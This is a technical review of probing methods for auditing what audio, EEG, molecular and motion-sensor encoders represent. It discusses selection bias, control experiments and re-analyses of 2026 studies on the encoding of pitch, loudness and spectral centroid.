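A network with twelve layers gives twelve scores for each feature, and the highest is probably an overestimate. If all twelve layers were equally good and their test scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would exceed the true value by 0.033 on average. Researchers avoid this by choosing the layer on separate validation data and scoring only that layer on the test set.

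In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured the effect of choosing the layer on test data for six models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. It raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data lost to it. Their probes were classifiers, but the same selection bias affects R².

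Because the ridge penalty depends on each coordinate's scale, researchers usually subtract the coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They should compute both statistics from the fitting data alone, as in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026). That study also avoids splitting any participant's data between training and validation in the inner cross-validation that sets the penalty.

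Rescaling the target only rescales the weights in the ridge solution, but it can matter a great deal for a probe trained in small steps. Martel and colleagues trained a linear probe this way to predict the spectral centroid of filtered white noise. R² was 0.97 when the centroid was in semitones, a logarithmic scale, and below −1 when it was in hertz. They concluded that the centroid in hertz lies on a curved surface in the embedding.

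Curvature can explain little of this failure, because the wrong scale lowers a linear probe's score by less than 0.1 over a tenfold range such as these filters' 500 to 5,000 Hz. Slow fitting is a more likely cause. The optimiser moves each weight by roughly 0.001 per step, so the probe's constant term could reach only about 31 in the full schedule of about 31,000 steps, while the targets were in the hundreds and thousands. The linear probe also did best on the two datasets with the most recordings, and therefore the most steps. Standardising the hertz values before fitting would separate the two explanations.

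After the linear probe, researchers fit at least one nonlinear probe to the same data. Nolasco and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which raised R² by at most 0.08 for any feature family. They suggested that such a shallow probe may be too weak to untangle these embeddings, so the small gain doesn't rule out that the embeddings encode the features nonlinearly.

### How averaging can raise a score

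A family's score is usually the unweighted mean of its features' R² values. Suppose four pitch features score 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.7. Their mean is 0.05, but it rises to 0.25 if researchers clip negative values to zero before averaging. Clipping raises the worst families most, so it shrinks the differences between families that claims about blind spots depend on. The median, here 0.15, limits the influence of one very bad feature without changing any score.

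Clipping can also hide evidence that an embedding contains something useful. In *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), a ridge probe for drowsiness scored −0.355 on people absent from the fitting data. Always guessing the fitting set's mean scored −0.413, because the new people had different typical values. The probe therefore did better than this guess, but clipping would set both scores to zero.

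Reporting a squared correlation instead of R² has a similar effect. The squared correlation is the R² the predictions would have after the best linear rescaling to the test answers, so it is never lower than the actual R². In *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026), one set of gene-expression predictions had a median R² of −0.012 and a median squared correlation of 0.232.

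Pooling datasets can raise a score much further. If two equally large datasets have mean pitches of 200 and 1,000 Hz, each with a standard deviation of 100 Hz, a probe that only recognises the dataset and predicts its mean pitch has an R² of 0 within each one. In the pooled data, the variance is 100² + 400² = 170,000, but the mean squared error is still 10,000, so R² is 1 − 10,000/170,000 ≈ 0.94.

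Nolasco and colleagues mixed six datasets in every fold, so differences between mosquitoes, dogs and birds may account for part of their family scores. An audit can avoid this by computing R² within each dataset, with that dataset's own variance as the denominator, as *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) does for its data sources. Subtracting each group's mean and then pooling is not always enough. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose correlations are 0 and 1. The pooled within-group correlation is 0.5, but doubling both variables in the second group raises it to 0.8 without changing either group's own correlation.

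### What each control isolates

To run a shuffled-target control, researchers randomly reassign the feature values among the fitting examples, refit the probe and score it on the true held-out values. Shuffling keeps the embeddings and the distribution of the target but breaks the link between them, so R² should be near or below zero. Jeon and colleagues shuffled the labels 500 times for one baseline, and no shuffled fit matched the real score. If labels follow a pattern over time, researchers can preserve it by moving whole sequences, as in *Refit the Probe* (2026). Researchers can't use shuffling to detect that the same dog appears on both sides of a split, because shuffling also breaks the link between the dog and its pitch.

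A random-initialisation control runs the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture. A S and colleagues tested eleven molecular properties, and the untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on all of them. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The trained network could design promising molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but the probes didn't detect what it had learned. Scores also vary between untrained networks. Jeon and colleagues found that two random initialisations of the same architecture differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a small advantage over a single untrained network is weak evidence that the probe has detected something learned in training.

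A raw-input control runs the same probe on the input itself, or on a simple summary of it, to test whether the encoder made the feature easier to read. Jeon and colleagues used the signal's power in five frequency bands, computed from each model's own preprocessed input so that the baseline and the encoder had the same information. For text, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses counts of short character sequences. The summary must not contain the answer, so A S and colleagues removed any descriptor that defined the target. If a strong nonlinear probe on the raw input also fails, the target may be too noisy or the dataset too small for any conclusion about the encoder.

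Garg combines such reference scores into one number. The floor $\rho_O^2$ is the best R² attainable from simple inputs and the ceiling $\rho_I^2$ is the best attainable from the full input. The share of the range between them that a probe on the embedding recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a result, $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82, although the drop in R² alone suggested a worse representation. A handcrafted feature has a ceiling of 1 if the encoder receives the same version of the input as the formula. Resampling or cropping the encoder's input can lower the ceiling.

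The table below gives likely interpretations of common patterns, assuming the shuffled control is near zero and the scores hold within each dataset.

| Trained, linear probe | Trained, nonlinear probe | Untrained, linear probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Training made the feature linearly accessible |
| High | High | High | The architecture or input format makes it accessible without training |
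| Low | High | Low | The feature is present in a nonlinear form, or the probe computes it |
| Low | Low | High | Training removed the feature or made it harder to read |
| Low | Low | Low | Undecided: lost information, a noisy target or too little data |

### Probing after removing a property

To test whether an embedding encodes a feature beyond a simpler, correlated property, researchers can remove that property from the embedding and probe what remains. The choice of probe then affects the result in an unexpected way.

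Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. The aim was to separate a molecule's geometry from its composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. With the embeddings in the rows of $X$ and six composition measurements in $Z$, Steier regressed $X$ on $Z$ and kept the residual

$$X_{\text{res}} = X - Z\hat\beta .$$

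Steier estimated $\hat\beta$ on the fitting folds only, then probed the residual for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Ridge regression scored about −0.003, while gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method that sums many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 across models. Subtracting the $\hat\beta$ fit had removed only the linear information about composition, so the trees could still predict atomic mass from the nonlinear information that remained.

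A small example shows how complete the rebuilding can be. Let the property $z$ have a standard normal distribution, and let the embedding be $(z, z^2, z^3)$. After a regression on $z$ and a constant, the first coordinate is 0 and the other two are

$$r_1 = z^2 - 1, \qquad r_2 = z^3 - 3z .$$

Neither $r_1$ nor $r_2$ correlates with $z$, so a linear probe scores 0. But a nonlinear probe can recover the property exactly, because $r_2/(r_1 - 2) = z(z^2 - 3)/(z^2 - 3) = z$.

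Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals. Linear probes suit the question of what remains linearly accessible, but the ridge score isn't evidence that composition is gone. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element proportions, which the regression had already removed, so ridge was almost certain to score zero.

The same problem affects another of Steier's results. For the HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property of molecules, ridge scored 0.331 on the residual from the ANI-2x model and a small neural network scored 0.784. Composition linearly explains 0.389 of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, which leaves 0.611 for everything uncorrelated with composition, so at least 0.17 of the neural network's score must come from composition that the network rebuilt. Steier instead attributes the difference between the two scores to geometric information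 in a nonlinear form.

### Comparing encoders

A fair comparison starts with giving every model the same examples, as Steier did with 2,000 molecules. The same examples can still favour one model if they better match how it was trained. Jeon and colleagues, for example, gave five-second windows of recordings to a model trained on thirty-second windows, and list such mismatches for each model.

Embedding width matters because a wider embedding gives the probe more weights to fit. Steier's embeddings had between 128 and 1,008 coordinates, and reducing them all to 128 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, preserved the ranking. For handcrafted features, researchers should report results from both the full and reduced embeddings, since the reduction can discard a feature stored in a low-variance direction. A wider embedding can also score worse. When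 Nolasco and colleagues joined the embeddings of all their models, the combined embedding did not always recover the important features best for birds, bats and speech, possibly because the probe overfitted.

The number of fitting examples must also be the same for every encoder. With 50 molecules, Steier's best model scored 0.296 on the geometric part of the HOMO-LUMO gap, higher than the 0.262 another model reached with 2,000. Comparing the encoders at several sample sizes shows whether their ranking depends on the amount of data.

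Uncertainty in comparisons between encoders should be calculated from paired differences, because the same hard examples affect every encoder's score. Suppose two encoders score 0.60 and 0.57 on a feature, each with a standard error of 0.04. If their errors were independent, the difference of 0.03 would have a standard error of 0.057. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2 \times 0.04^2 \times (1 - 0.9)}$, or about 0.018. Researchers can estimate this standard error by repeatedly resampling the held-out subjects, keeping each subject's recordings together, and recomputing the difference.

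Refitting a ridge probe on a fixed split gives the same answer every time, so it can't show how much the results vary. With 88 features, researchers also need to correct for multiple comparisons, because at the 5% level four or five features would differ by chance between equally good encoders.

### Predicting the embedding from the features

Even a fair audit can't rank features by how much they shape an embedding. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the speech encoder wav2vec2.0. Linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone, a basic speech sound, with 70.3%. The tasks have different classes and chance levels, so the two figures aren't on the same scale. They also come from different layers, the twelfth for speakers and the ninth for phones. In the ninth layer, speaker accuracy was 63.6%, lower than phone accuracy.

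A deeper problem is that a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how much of the embedding's variance a feature accounts for. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for the other. The second is 1 for one phone and −1 for the other, plus noise with a variance of 1. If both speakers and both phones are equally common, a probe identifies the speaker every time and the phone 84% of the time, but speaker identity accounts for 0.5% of the embedding's variance and the phone for about 50%.

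Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the regression. Their "encoding probe" uses ridge regression to predict the embedding from sets of features. For speech these included acoustic measurements, phone probabilities and speaker labels. They fitted it once with all the sets and again with one set $S$ removed. That set's own contribution is the loss

$$\Delta_S = R^2_{\text{all}} - R^2_{\text{all without } S}.$$

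For every set, $\Delta_S$ is a share of the embedding's variance, so the contributions have the same unit. $\Delta_S$ measures only what the other sets can't supply. If two sets contained identical information, removing either one alone would change nothing, but removing both might change a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses the same subtraction in predicting brain activity, and the variance shared between its feature sets was about 22%.

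In the original wav2vec2.0, and in a version tuned to transcribe speech, removing either the acoustic or the phonetic set reduced the explained variance more than removing speaker identity did, in every layer. Speaker identity mattered least in the transcription model. In a version tuned to recognise speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance of the top layers, and removing the other sets changed almost nothing. Linear probes could still recover phones from those layers with accuracy above the baseline, so a model can still represent a feature that accounts for almost none of the variance.

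A second experiment compared the grammatical role of words with word identity, using fixed word vectors to represent identity. Word identity contributed more in both speech and text models, but removing grammatical role also reduced the score. The models therefore encoded some grammar beyond what word identity could explain, at least as far as those vectors and a linear regression could capture identity.

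Removing a set also leaves the regression with fewer inputs, which might lower the score by itself. Shen and colleagues tested this by shuffling a set's values across examples instead of removing them, and the results were nearly the same. The size of a set still affects its apparent importance. When they reduced the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same number as in the acoustic set, their contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same feature set across models more than rankings of different sets.

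## Audits of audio encoders: loudness, pitch and spectrum

Two audits from the summer of 2026 reported three gaps in what probes could recover from audio encoders. Nolasco and colleagues recovered pitch poorly from encoders of animal sound. Martel and colleagues couldn't recover the spectral centroid with a linear probe from most encoders they tested, and couldn't recover loudness from three of them with any probe. Only the loudness gap clearly reflects something the encoders don't represent. The centroid gap probably comes from how the researchers fitted the probe, and the cause of the pitch gap is still unknown.

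### Six encoders of animal sound

The encoders in the animal study differ in design and training. BirdNET and Perch learned to classify bird sounds from labelled recordings, and EffNet_all learned from labelled animal and general sounds. BEATs and BirdMAE learned without labels, BEATs from general audio and BirdMAE from animal recordings. NatureLM combines label-free training with a language model. The test recordings were 14,206 clips of birds, 7,036 of spoken words, 5,987 of bats, 5,407 of mosquitoes, 1,004 of marine mammals and 414 of dogs. Nolasco and colleagues averaged each encoder's last-layer vectors over each clip.

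Loudness (0.76) and spectral shape were the best-recovered feature families, and pitch (0.33) was the worst. Together, the models' lists of their five best-recovered features included several MFCCs, which describe the spectrum's broad shape, and no pitch features. BirdMAE and BEATs did best across the feature families. Nolasco and colleagues suggest that training without labels preserves more general acoustic properties, but the encoders also differ in architecture and training data.

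They also used ridge regression to predict each encoder's embedding from each of the others. Most encoders could partly predict BirdMAE and EffNet_all, while BirdNET was the hardest to predict. They conclude that the encoders hold complementary information, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because a linear probe can fail to predict an embedding that adds no information, such as one made of the squares of another encoder's outputs.

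Better evidence comes from joining the six embeddings into one of 6,400 coordinates. The joined embedding scored best for most feature families, but it scored below a single encoder for some bird, bat and speech features. Joining loses no information. A linear probe on the joined embedding could give zero weight to five encoders and copy the best probe for the sixth, so with unlimited data it would do at least as well. A lower score on the data the probe was meant to fit must therefore come from fitting error, apart from chance differences in the held-out clips. The argument is weaker for a probe fitted to all six datasets and scored on one, because the best overall fit may have larger errors on birds in exchange for smaller errors elsewhere.

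The likely size of the fitting error is easy to estimate. In ordinary regression with normally distributed inputs, $n$ fitting examples and $p$ weights, the expected held-out error exceeds that of the best linear probe by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

Each fold left about 27,200 clips for fitting. With that many clips, fitting multiplies the best attainable error by 1.05 for an encoder with 1,280 coordinates and by 1.31 for the joined embedding, so joining has to cut the best attainable error by about a fifth to match a single encoder. A well-chosen ridge penalty would reduce this added error, but Nolasco and colleagues don't report tuning it.

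Differences between datasets may have raised the family scores. Suppose a share $b$ of a feature's variance lies between datasets, and the probe predicts every dataset's mean correctly. Then

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = b + (1-b)\,R^2_{\text{within}}.$$

If $b$ were 0.70 for loudness and 0.16 for pitch, pooled scores of 0.76 and 0.33 would both correspond to an R² of 0.20 within datasets. A large $b$ for loudness is plausible, because recorded level depends on the microphone and its distance from the animal. But pooling alone probably doesn't explain the ranking, because Nolasco and colleagues also broke their results down by dataset and found that loudness was generally well recovered and pitch was not.

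That breakdown compared each feature's R² with its relevance to the task, such as telling species apart. They measured relevance by normalised mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(X;Y) = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that the feature $X$ removes. Besides pitch for birds and dogs and loudness for mosquitoes and bats, MFCCs ranked high for marine mammals and speech. For speech, no single encoder reliably captured half of the ten most relevant features.

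### Possible causes of the pitch gap

Nolasco and colleagues name three reasons to doubt the pitch result: the software that measured pitch, the averaging over time, and the use of a single layer.

The evidence against the pitch-tracking software comes from *Bioacoustic fundamental frequency estimation* (Best, Araya-Salas and colleagues, 2025), which tested pitch trackers on more than 250,000 calls from 14 groups of mammals and birds. Human annotators traced or checked the reference pitch for many calls, and automatic procedures supplied it for others. Many trackers search only the frequencies of speech and music, so Best and colleagues slowed rodent calls by a factor of 50 and bat calls by a factor of 20 before running the trackers. Nolasco and colleagues describe no such step. Even on the slowed recordings, PRAAT, a standard program for speech, made octave errors on calls with strong harmonics.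 Where the fundamental frequency stood out poorly from the surrounding sound, a network retrained on the same animals placed a median of only 67% of frames within half a semitone of the reference. Some animal sounds, such as the echolocation clicks of dolphins, aren't periodic and have no fundamental frequency.

Even a few octave errors in pitch tracking lower R² substantially. Suppose a tracker reports a random one in ten recordings an octave (12 semitones) too low. These errors add a variance of 144 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 13 square semitones. If true pitch has a standard deviation of 4 semitones, its variance is 16, so an encoder that represents true pitch perfectly would score only 16/(16 + 13), or about 0.55.

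Pitch features were among the most relevant for separating bird species and individual dogs, so the software's output for these animals cannot have been pure noise. The output carried information about the animals, but not necessarily about their pitch, because a tracker that finds no pitch in calls above its range would also separate high-voiced species from low-voiced ones.

Averaging over time should affect some pitch features far more than others. If a weighted sum of each moment's vector gives the pitch at that moment, the same weighted sum of the averaged vector gives the average pitch. But a call that rises from 200 to 400 Hz has the same average pitch as one that falls from 400 to 200 Hz, so a probe can recover the slope only if the individual vectors already encode it. The ten pitch features included ranges and slopes as well as levels, so a single score for the whole family doesn't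 show this difference.

Silence also complicates pitch, which exists only while the animal is calling, because the averaged vector covers the whole clip. If silent moments contribute zero to the weighted sum, a 400 Hz call that fills half a clip and a 200 Hz call that fills all of it both give 200. Loudness doesn't have this problem because it is defined at every moment.

Studies of human speech suggest that pooled embeddings still encode average pitch. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, averaged the output of every layer of 11 speech encoders over time, then used a small neural network to classify each recording's pitch as high, normal or low. Each encoder's best layer gave between 92% and 94% accuracy on 23,603 validation recordings. These figures may be inflated because the training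 and validation sets were not separated by speaker. The three pitch labels were also coarse.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) removed all three doubts in one experiment. Their reference pitch came from a laryngograph, which records vocal fold vibration through the neck. They probed single 20-millisecond frames, without averaging, in all twelve layers of the encoders HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and tested on speakers absent from the fitting data. In the lowest layers, a small neural probe recovered pitch in hertz with an R² of 0.89 for HuBERT and 0.92 for wav2vec 2.0, but R² fell to about 0.7 in the middle layers.

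A poor choice of layer thus lowered the score by about 0.2 in these two encoders, and even their worst layers scored about twice the 0.33 that Nolasco and colleagues found. Layer choice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pitch gap, unless the animal encoders lose much more pitch information in their deeper layers. The comparison doesn't show whether the rest of the gap is tracker error or lost information, because Tanibata and colleagues used different encoders, clean read speech and pitch at single moments. A direct test would run the six animal encoders on the calls that Best and colleagues collected, with the checked pitch values as targets.

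### Pitch and prosody across the layers of speech encoders

Layer-by-layer studies show that "pitch" covers several properties, which are easiest to recover at different depths. Tanibata and colleagues tested both absolute pitch, in hertz, and relative pitch, meaning whether each frame was above or below the speaker's median. Relative pitch was easiest to recover in the middle of the network, where absolute pitch was hardest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied little between layers, from about 0.80 to 0.86. An audit of only the middle layers would therefore find a gap for absolute pitch but not for relative pitch.

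The F1 score for locating the stressed syllable in a word also peaked in the middle layers, at 0.88 in wav2vec 2.0, and dropped to 0.64 in the top two layers. These figures are less certain because the stress data consisted of only 4.6 minutes of speech from ten speakers. Still, the drop shows how an audit of the last layer can miss information that was well represented a few layers earlier.

Chiu and colleagues found a similar spread across layers. Pitch was most accessible between layers 0 and 3 in all 11 encoders. Tempo, or speaking rate, peaked between layers 8 and 11 in the twelve-layer models and at the last layer in three of the larger ones. Five networks trained to recognise speakers identified them with about 98% accuracy but reached only 67% to 69% for tempo, compared with 85% to 88% for the general speech encoders at their best layers. A speaker's identity doesn't depend on how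 fast a sentence is spoken, so training a network to recognise speakers does little to make it keep tempo.

Much of the pitch information is available almost from the start of training. In the lowest layers, Tanibata and colleagues measured an R² of about 0.82 for pitch after 10,000 of 650,000 updates, and relative pitch had an F1 of 0.74 after only 100. By contrast, the score for identifying speech sounds rose from 0.18 after 100 updates to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. The architecture and the input may therefore supply much of what a pitch probe detects, but Tanibata and colleagues did not test this with a fully untrained network.

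*InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) tested encoders without labels by making two altered copies of each recording, using noise, pitch shifts of up to four semitones, volume changes and masking. The study measured how well each layer's vectors matched at corresponding moments in the two copies. The match stayed good throughout HuBERT and WavLM but worsened suddenly about 90% of the way through wav2vec 2.0. The test combined all the alterations, so it can't show which one caused the change. A good match also doesn't show that a layer has discarded pitch, because two vectors can be close overall and still differ along a direction that encodes pitch.

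### Four acoustic properties in CLAP

Martel and colleagues avoided the problem of unreliable pitch trackers by choosing properties that they could set or compute for any sound. CLAP, their encoder trained on sounds and written descriptions, turns each recording into 512 numbers. Their targets were reverberation time, loudness, the spectral centroid in hertz, and the same centroid in semitones relative to 440 Hz:

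$$\mathrm{RP} = 12 \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{SC}}{440}.$$

They call this last quantity "relative pitch", but it measures the brightness of the spectrum rather than the fundamental frequency. Its scores are therefore not direct evidence about the pitch gap in the animal encoders.

The five datasets were artificial white noise, single notes from 1,006 instruments, speech, unmastered music mixes and mastered songs. A linear probe, a small neural network and a kernel probe were each fitted to every target. The kernel probe predicts from a recording's similarity to up to 10,000 fitting examples. The table shows R² for the linear and kernel probes.

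| Target | Probe | White noise | Notes | Speech | Music mixes | Mastered songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | Linear | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Reverberation | Kernel | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Loudness | Linear | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Loudness | Kernel | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Centroid, hertz | Linear | below −1 | 0.43 | below −1 | below −1 | −0.06 |
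| Centroid, hertz | Kernel | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Centroid, semitones | Linear | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Centroid, semitones | Kernel | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

For every property and dataset, at least one probe recovered the property from CLAP's embeddings. Another test suggests that the reverberation probe detected more than a side effect of the simulated rooms. Martel and colleagues applied the probe fitted on speech recordings to CLAP's embeddings of written phrases. It predicted reverberation times of 0.82 seconds for "slightly reverberant", 1.10 for "moderately reverberant" and 1.80 for "highly reverberant". The match was imperfect, since it predicted only 0.89 seconds for "cathedral" and 1.13 for "concert hall". Predictions for loudness phrases followed no consistent order, even though loudness was easy to recover from audio.

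Martel and colleagues also compared the weights of probes fitted on different datasets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and averages about 0.035 in absolute value for random ones. For loudness, every pair of datasets had a similarity between 0.29 and 0.60. For the centroid in semitones, most pairs were near chance, and only the two music datasets were clearly above it, at 0.44. If fundamental frequency behaves like the centroid, this may also help explain the pitch gap in the animal study, because a single linear probe for bats, birds and speech could use a shared direction for loudness but would have to combine several for pitch. The evidence is indirect, since probes with different weights can still make similar predictions.

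### Why the centroid in hertz defeated the linear probe

Slow fitting explains the linear probe's failure in hertz better than the curved encoding that Martel and colleagues propose. Even if the encoding were curved, a well-fitted linear probe would not score far below 0, because it could score about 0 by predicting the mean for every input.

Martel and colleagues mention no standardisation of the targets, so the optimiser's small steps limit how high the predictions can go. After $T$ steps, no weight can be much larger than $0.001\,T$. For an embedding of length 1, which is the length they used for the kernel probe, the largest possible prediction is then about

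$$0.001\,T\,(\sqrt{512} + 1).$$

The next table applies this formula to the full schedule of 100 passes through each dataset.

| Dataset | Steps | Largest possible prediction | Linear R² in hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered songs | 165,000 | 3,900 Hz | −0.06 |
| Notes | 96,000 | 2,300 Hz | 0.43 |
| White noise | 31,000 | 740 Hz | below −1 |
| Speech | 14,000 | 330 Hz | below −1 |
| Music mixes | 11,000 | 250 Hz | below −1 |

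The filters for white noise were centred between 500 and 5,000 Hz, so most of the targets were higher than the linear probe could predict. It scored below −1 on exactly the three datasets where its output could not have reached 1,000 Hz. Neither nonlinear probe had this limit. The kernel probe is solved exactly in one calculation, and the neural network multiplies two layers of weights, so its output can grow much faster. Comparing the linear and nonlinear probes therefore also meant comparing fitting methods.

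Slow fitting could also explain why the linear probe's predictions correlated negatively with the true centroid on speech, at −0.29. A probe whose predictions are all far too low will first adjust its weights to raise every prediction. This moves the weights toward the average embedding, so the predictions may correlate either positively or negatively with the centroid. Martel and colleagues instead interpret the negative correlation as the probe finding the wrong direction.

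An experiment on training-set size provides independent support. With 4,200 mastered songs, the linear probe scored 0.73 for reverberation but below −1 for both loudness and the centroid in semitones. With 210,000 songs, loudness reached 0.89 and the centroid 0.79. Martel and colleagues conclude that these two properties need more data. However, an exact linear regression with 513 weights and 4,200 examples should have only about 14% more error than the best linear probe, so loudness should score near 0.87. The smaller training set also meant fewer training steps, about 1,700. Reverberation targets lie between 0 and 2, close to where the weights start, while loudness targets lie between −40 and −10.

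The encoding may still be partly nonlinear. With targets in semitones, which are small numbers, the kernel probe beat the linear one by 0.12 on notes and on speech. The largest difference, 0.34, was on music mixes, where the linear probe had only 11,000 steps. On mastered songs, the semitone probe was still improving between 8,000 and 16,000 steps, so slow fitting may account for part of that difference too. An exact ridge regression on the same embeddings would show how much of the difference is due to the encoding.

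The same doubt applies to eight further encoders that Martel and colleagues tested on speech. For the centroid in semitones, a linear probe scored at least 0.74 on all eight. For the centroid in hertz, it scored 0.60 and 0.67 on two versions of MS-CLAP, another audio-text model, and below or near 0 on the other six, while kernel probes scored between 0.82 and 0.94. The MS-CLAP results, which Martel and colleagues call remarkable, may reflect larger embedding values. According to the formula, the largest possible prediction grows with the size of these values, so an encoder that outputs larger numbers would let the probe reach higher frequencies in the same number of steps, even if it represented the centroid no better.

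### Loudness and amplitude normalisation

Fitting problems can't explain how the eight encoders differed on loudness. A linear probe scored 0.97 on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and 0.93 on the 2023 version of MS-CLAP. On wav2vec 2.0, WavLM-Large and the music model MERT, the linear probe and the neural network both scored within 0.02 of zero. The kernel probe did worse, scoring between −0.29 and −0.50, because it fitted chance patterns that didn't hold for new recordings.

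The reason is in the encoders' design. Before wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM-Large process a recording $x$, a normalisation step subtracts its mean $\bar x$ and divides by its standard deviation $s_x$. If someone turns the volume up by a factor $a$, the result doesn't change:

$$\frac{ax - a\bar x}{a s_x} = \frac{x - \bar x}{s_x}.$$

Quiet and loud copies of a recording therefore produce the same embedding, so no probe could distinguish them. MERT normalises inside its first layers, with the same effect. WavLM-Base, a smaller relative of WavLM-Large, scored 0.68 with a linear probe and 0.81 with the neural network. In this case researchers can show from the equation alone that the embedding does not represent loudness, and the failed probes confirm it.

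The equation covers only changes in volume. Speaking loudly also changes the sound of the voice, and an encoder can detect that change after normalisation. Martel and colleagues excluded this cue by setting every recording's level at random. Chiu and colleagues kept the natural levels of their recordings and used probes to classify energy as high, normal or low. Accuracy was 73% for WavLM-Large, which normalises its input, and 70% for WavLM-Base, which does not. If Chiu and colleagues kept the normalisation step, the WavLM-Large probes must have relied on other properties of the voice or the recording that correlate with energy.

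Energy was also the hardest property to recover from all 11 of their speech encoders, well behind pitch. Nolasco and colleagues found the reverse order for animal sounds. Normalisation can't fully explain the low energy scores, since WavLM-Base scored low as well. The two studies differ in their encoders, layers, recordings and scoring, so we can't assume that either order holds for audio encoders in general.

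## Audits of motion-sensor and brain-signal models

Two audits from the spring of 2026 disagree even more than the audio studies do. In one, researchers found that a human activity recognition network barely encodes several standard measurements of motion. In the other, researchers concluded that three EEG models encode about 90% of the clinical features tested and use most of them. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups fitted and scored their probes.

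### Motion features in an activity-recognition network

Activity-recognition systems use body-worn motion sensors to tell whether a person is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. In *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that learns this task from raw signals also learns the measurements engineers used to compute by hand. They trained TimesNet, a general-purpose network for time series, on each of five public datasets, then froze it and used ridge regression to predict six families of handcrafted features from its embeddings. In four of the datasets, the training and test sets had no people in common. In the fifth, Daphnet, which covers people with Parkinson's disease, two patients had recordings in both. The table shows the average R² across the five datasets.

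| Feature family | What it measures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | The levels below which given shares of the samples fall | 0.57 |
| Spectral | Magnitude and phase of the short-time spectrum | 0.49 |
| Filterbank | Energy in each frequency band | 0.48 |
| Temporal crossing | How often the signal crosses zero or its mean | 0.27 |
| Statistics | Mean, minimum, maximum and spread | 0.22 |
| Autocorrelation | Similarity between the signal and delayed copies of itself | −0.09 |

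An untrained TimesNet scored 0.93 for filterbank features and 0.89 for quantiles, so training roughly halved the first score and cut the second by a third. Yao and colleagues conclude that training on activity labels reorganises the embedding around differences between activities and preserves less of the signal's other properties. This is plausible, because a vigorous walk and a gentle walk have the same label.

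But the comparison with the untrained network doesn't isolate that effect, because the encoder and the probe were trained on data from the same people. The trained encoder may separate activities more cleanly for those people than for anyone else, in which case the relation the probe learns between embedding and feature won't hold for new people. An untrained network has no such bias toward the training set, so part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.48 could come from the encoder overfitting. Researchers could test this by fitting the probe on people whose data wasn't used to train the encoder.

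Yao and colleagues used only linear probes, and TimesNet's success at recognising activities suggests that a nonlinear probe would recover more. On UCI-HAR, a dataset of people carrying a phone at the waist, TimesNet reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) of 92.7%, so its embeddings must contain some information about features that differ between those activities. For example, if differences between activities accounted for 60% of the variance in an autocorrelation feature, a nonlinear probe that nearly always identified the activity could predict that activity's average value and explain close to 60% of the variance.

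Yao and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the handcrafted features. Spectral features accounted for 39.5% of the forest's total feature importance and statistics for 19.3%, but the probe recovered these families with an R² of only 0.49 and 0.22. Yao and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what matters for the task and what the network encodes. However, importance measures what this forest relied on, and another classifier could reach the same answer from different features. Families with more features also tend to get a larger share of the importance. TimesNet matched the forest on UCI-HAR, beat it by about one point on another dataset and trailed it by three to six points on the other three.

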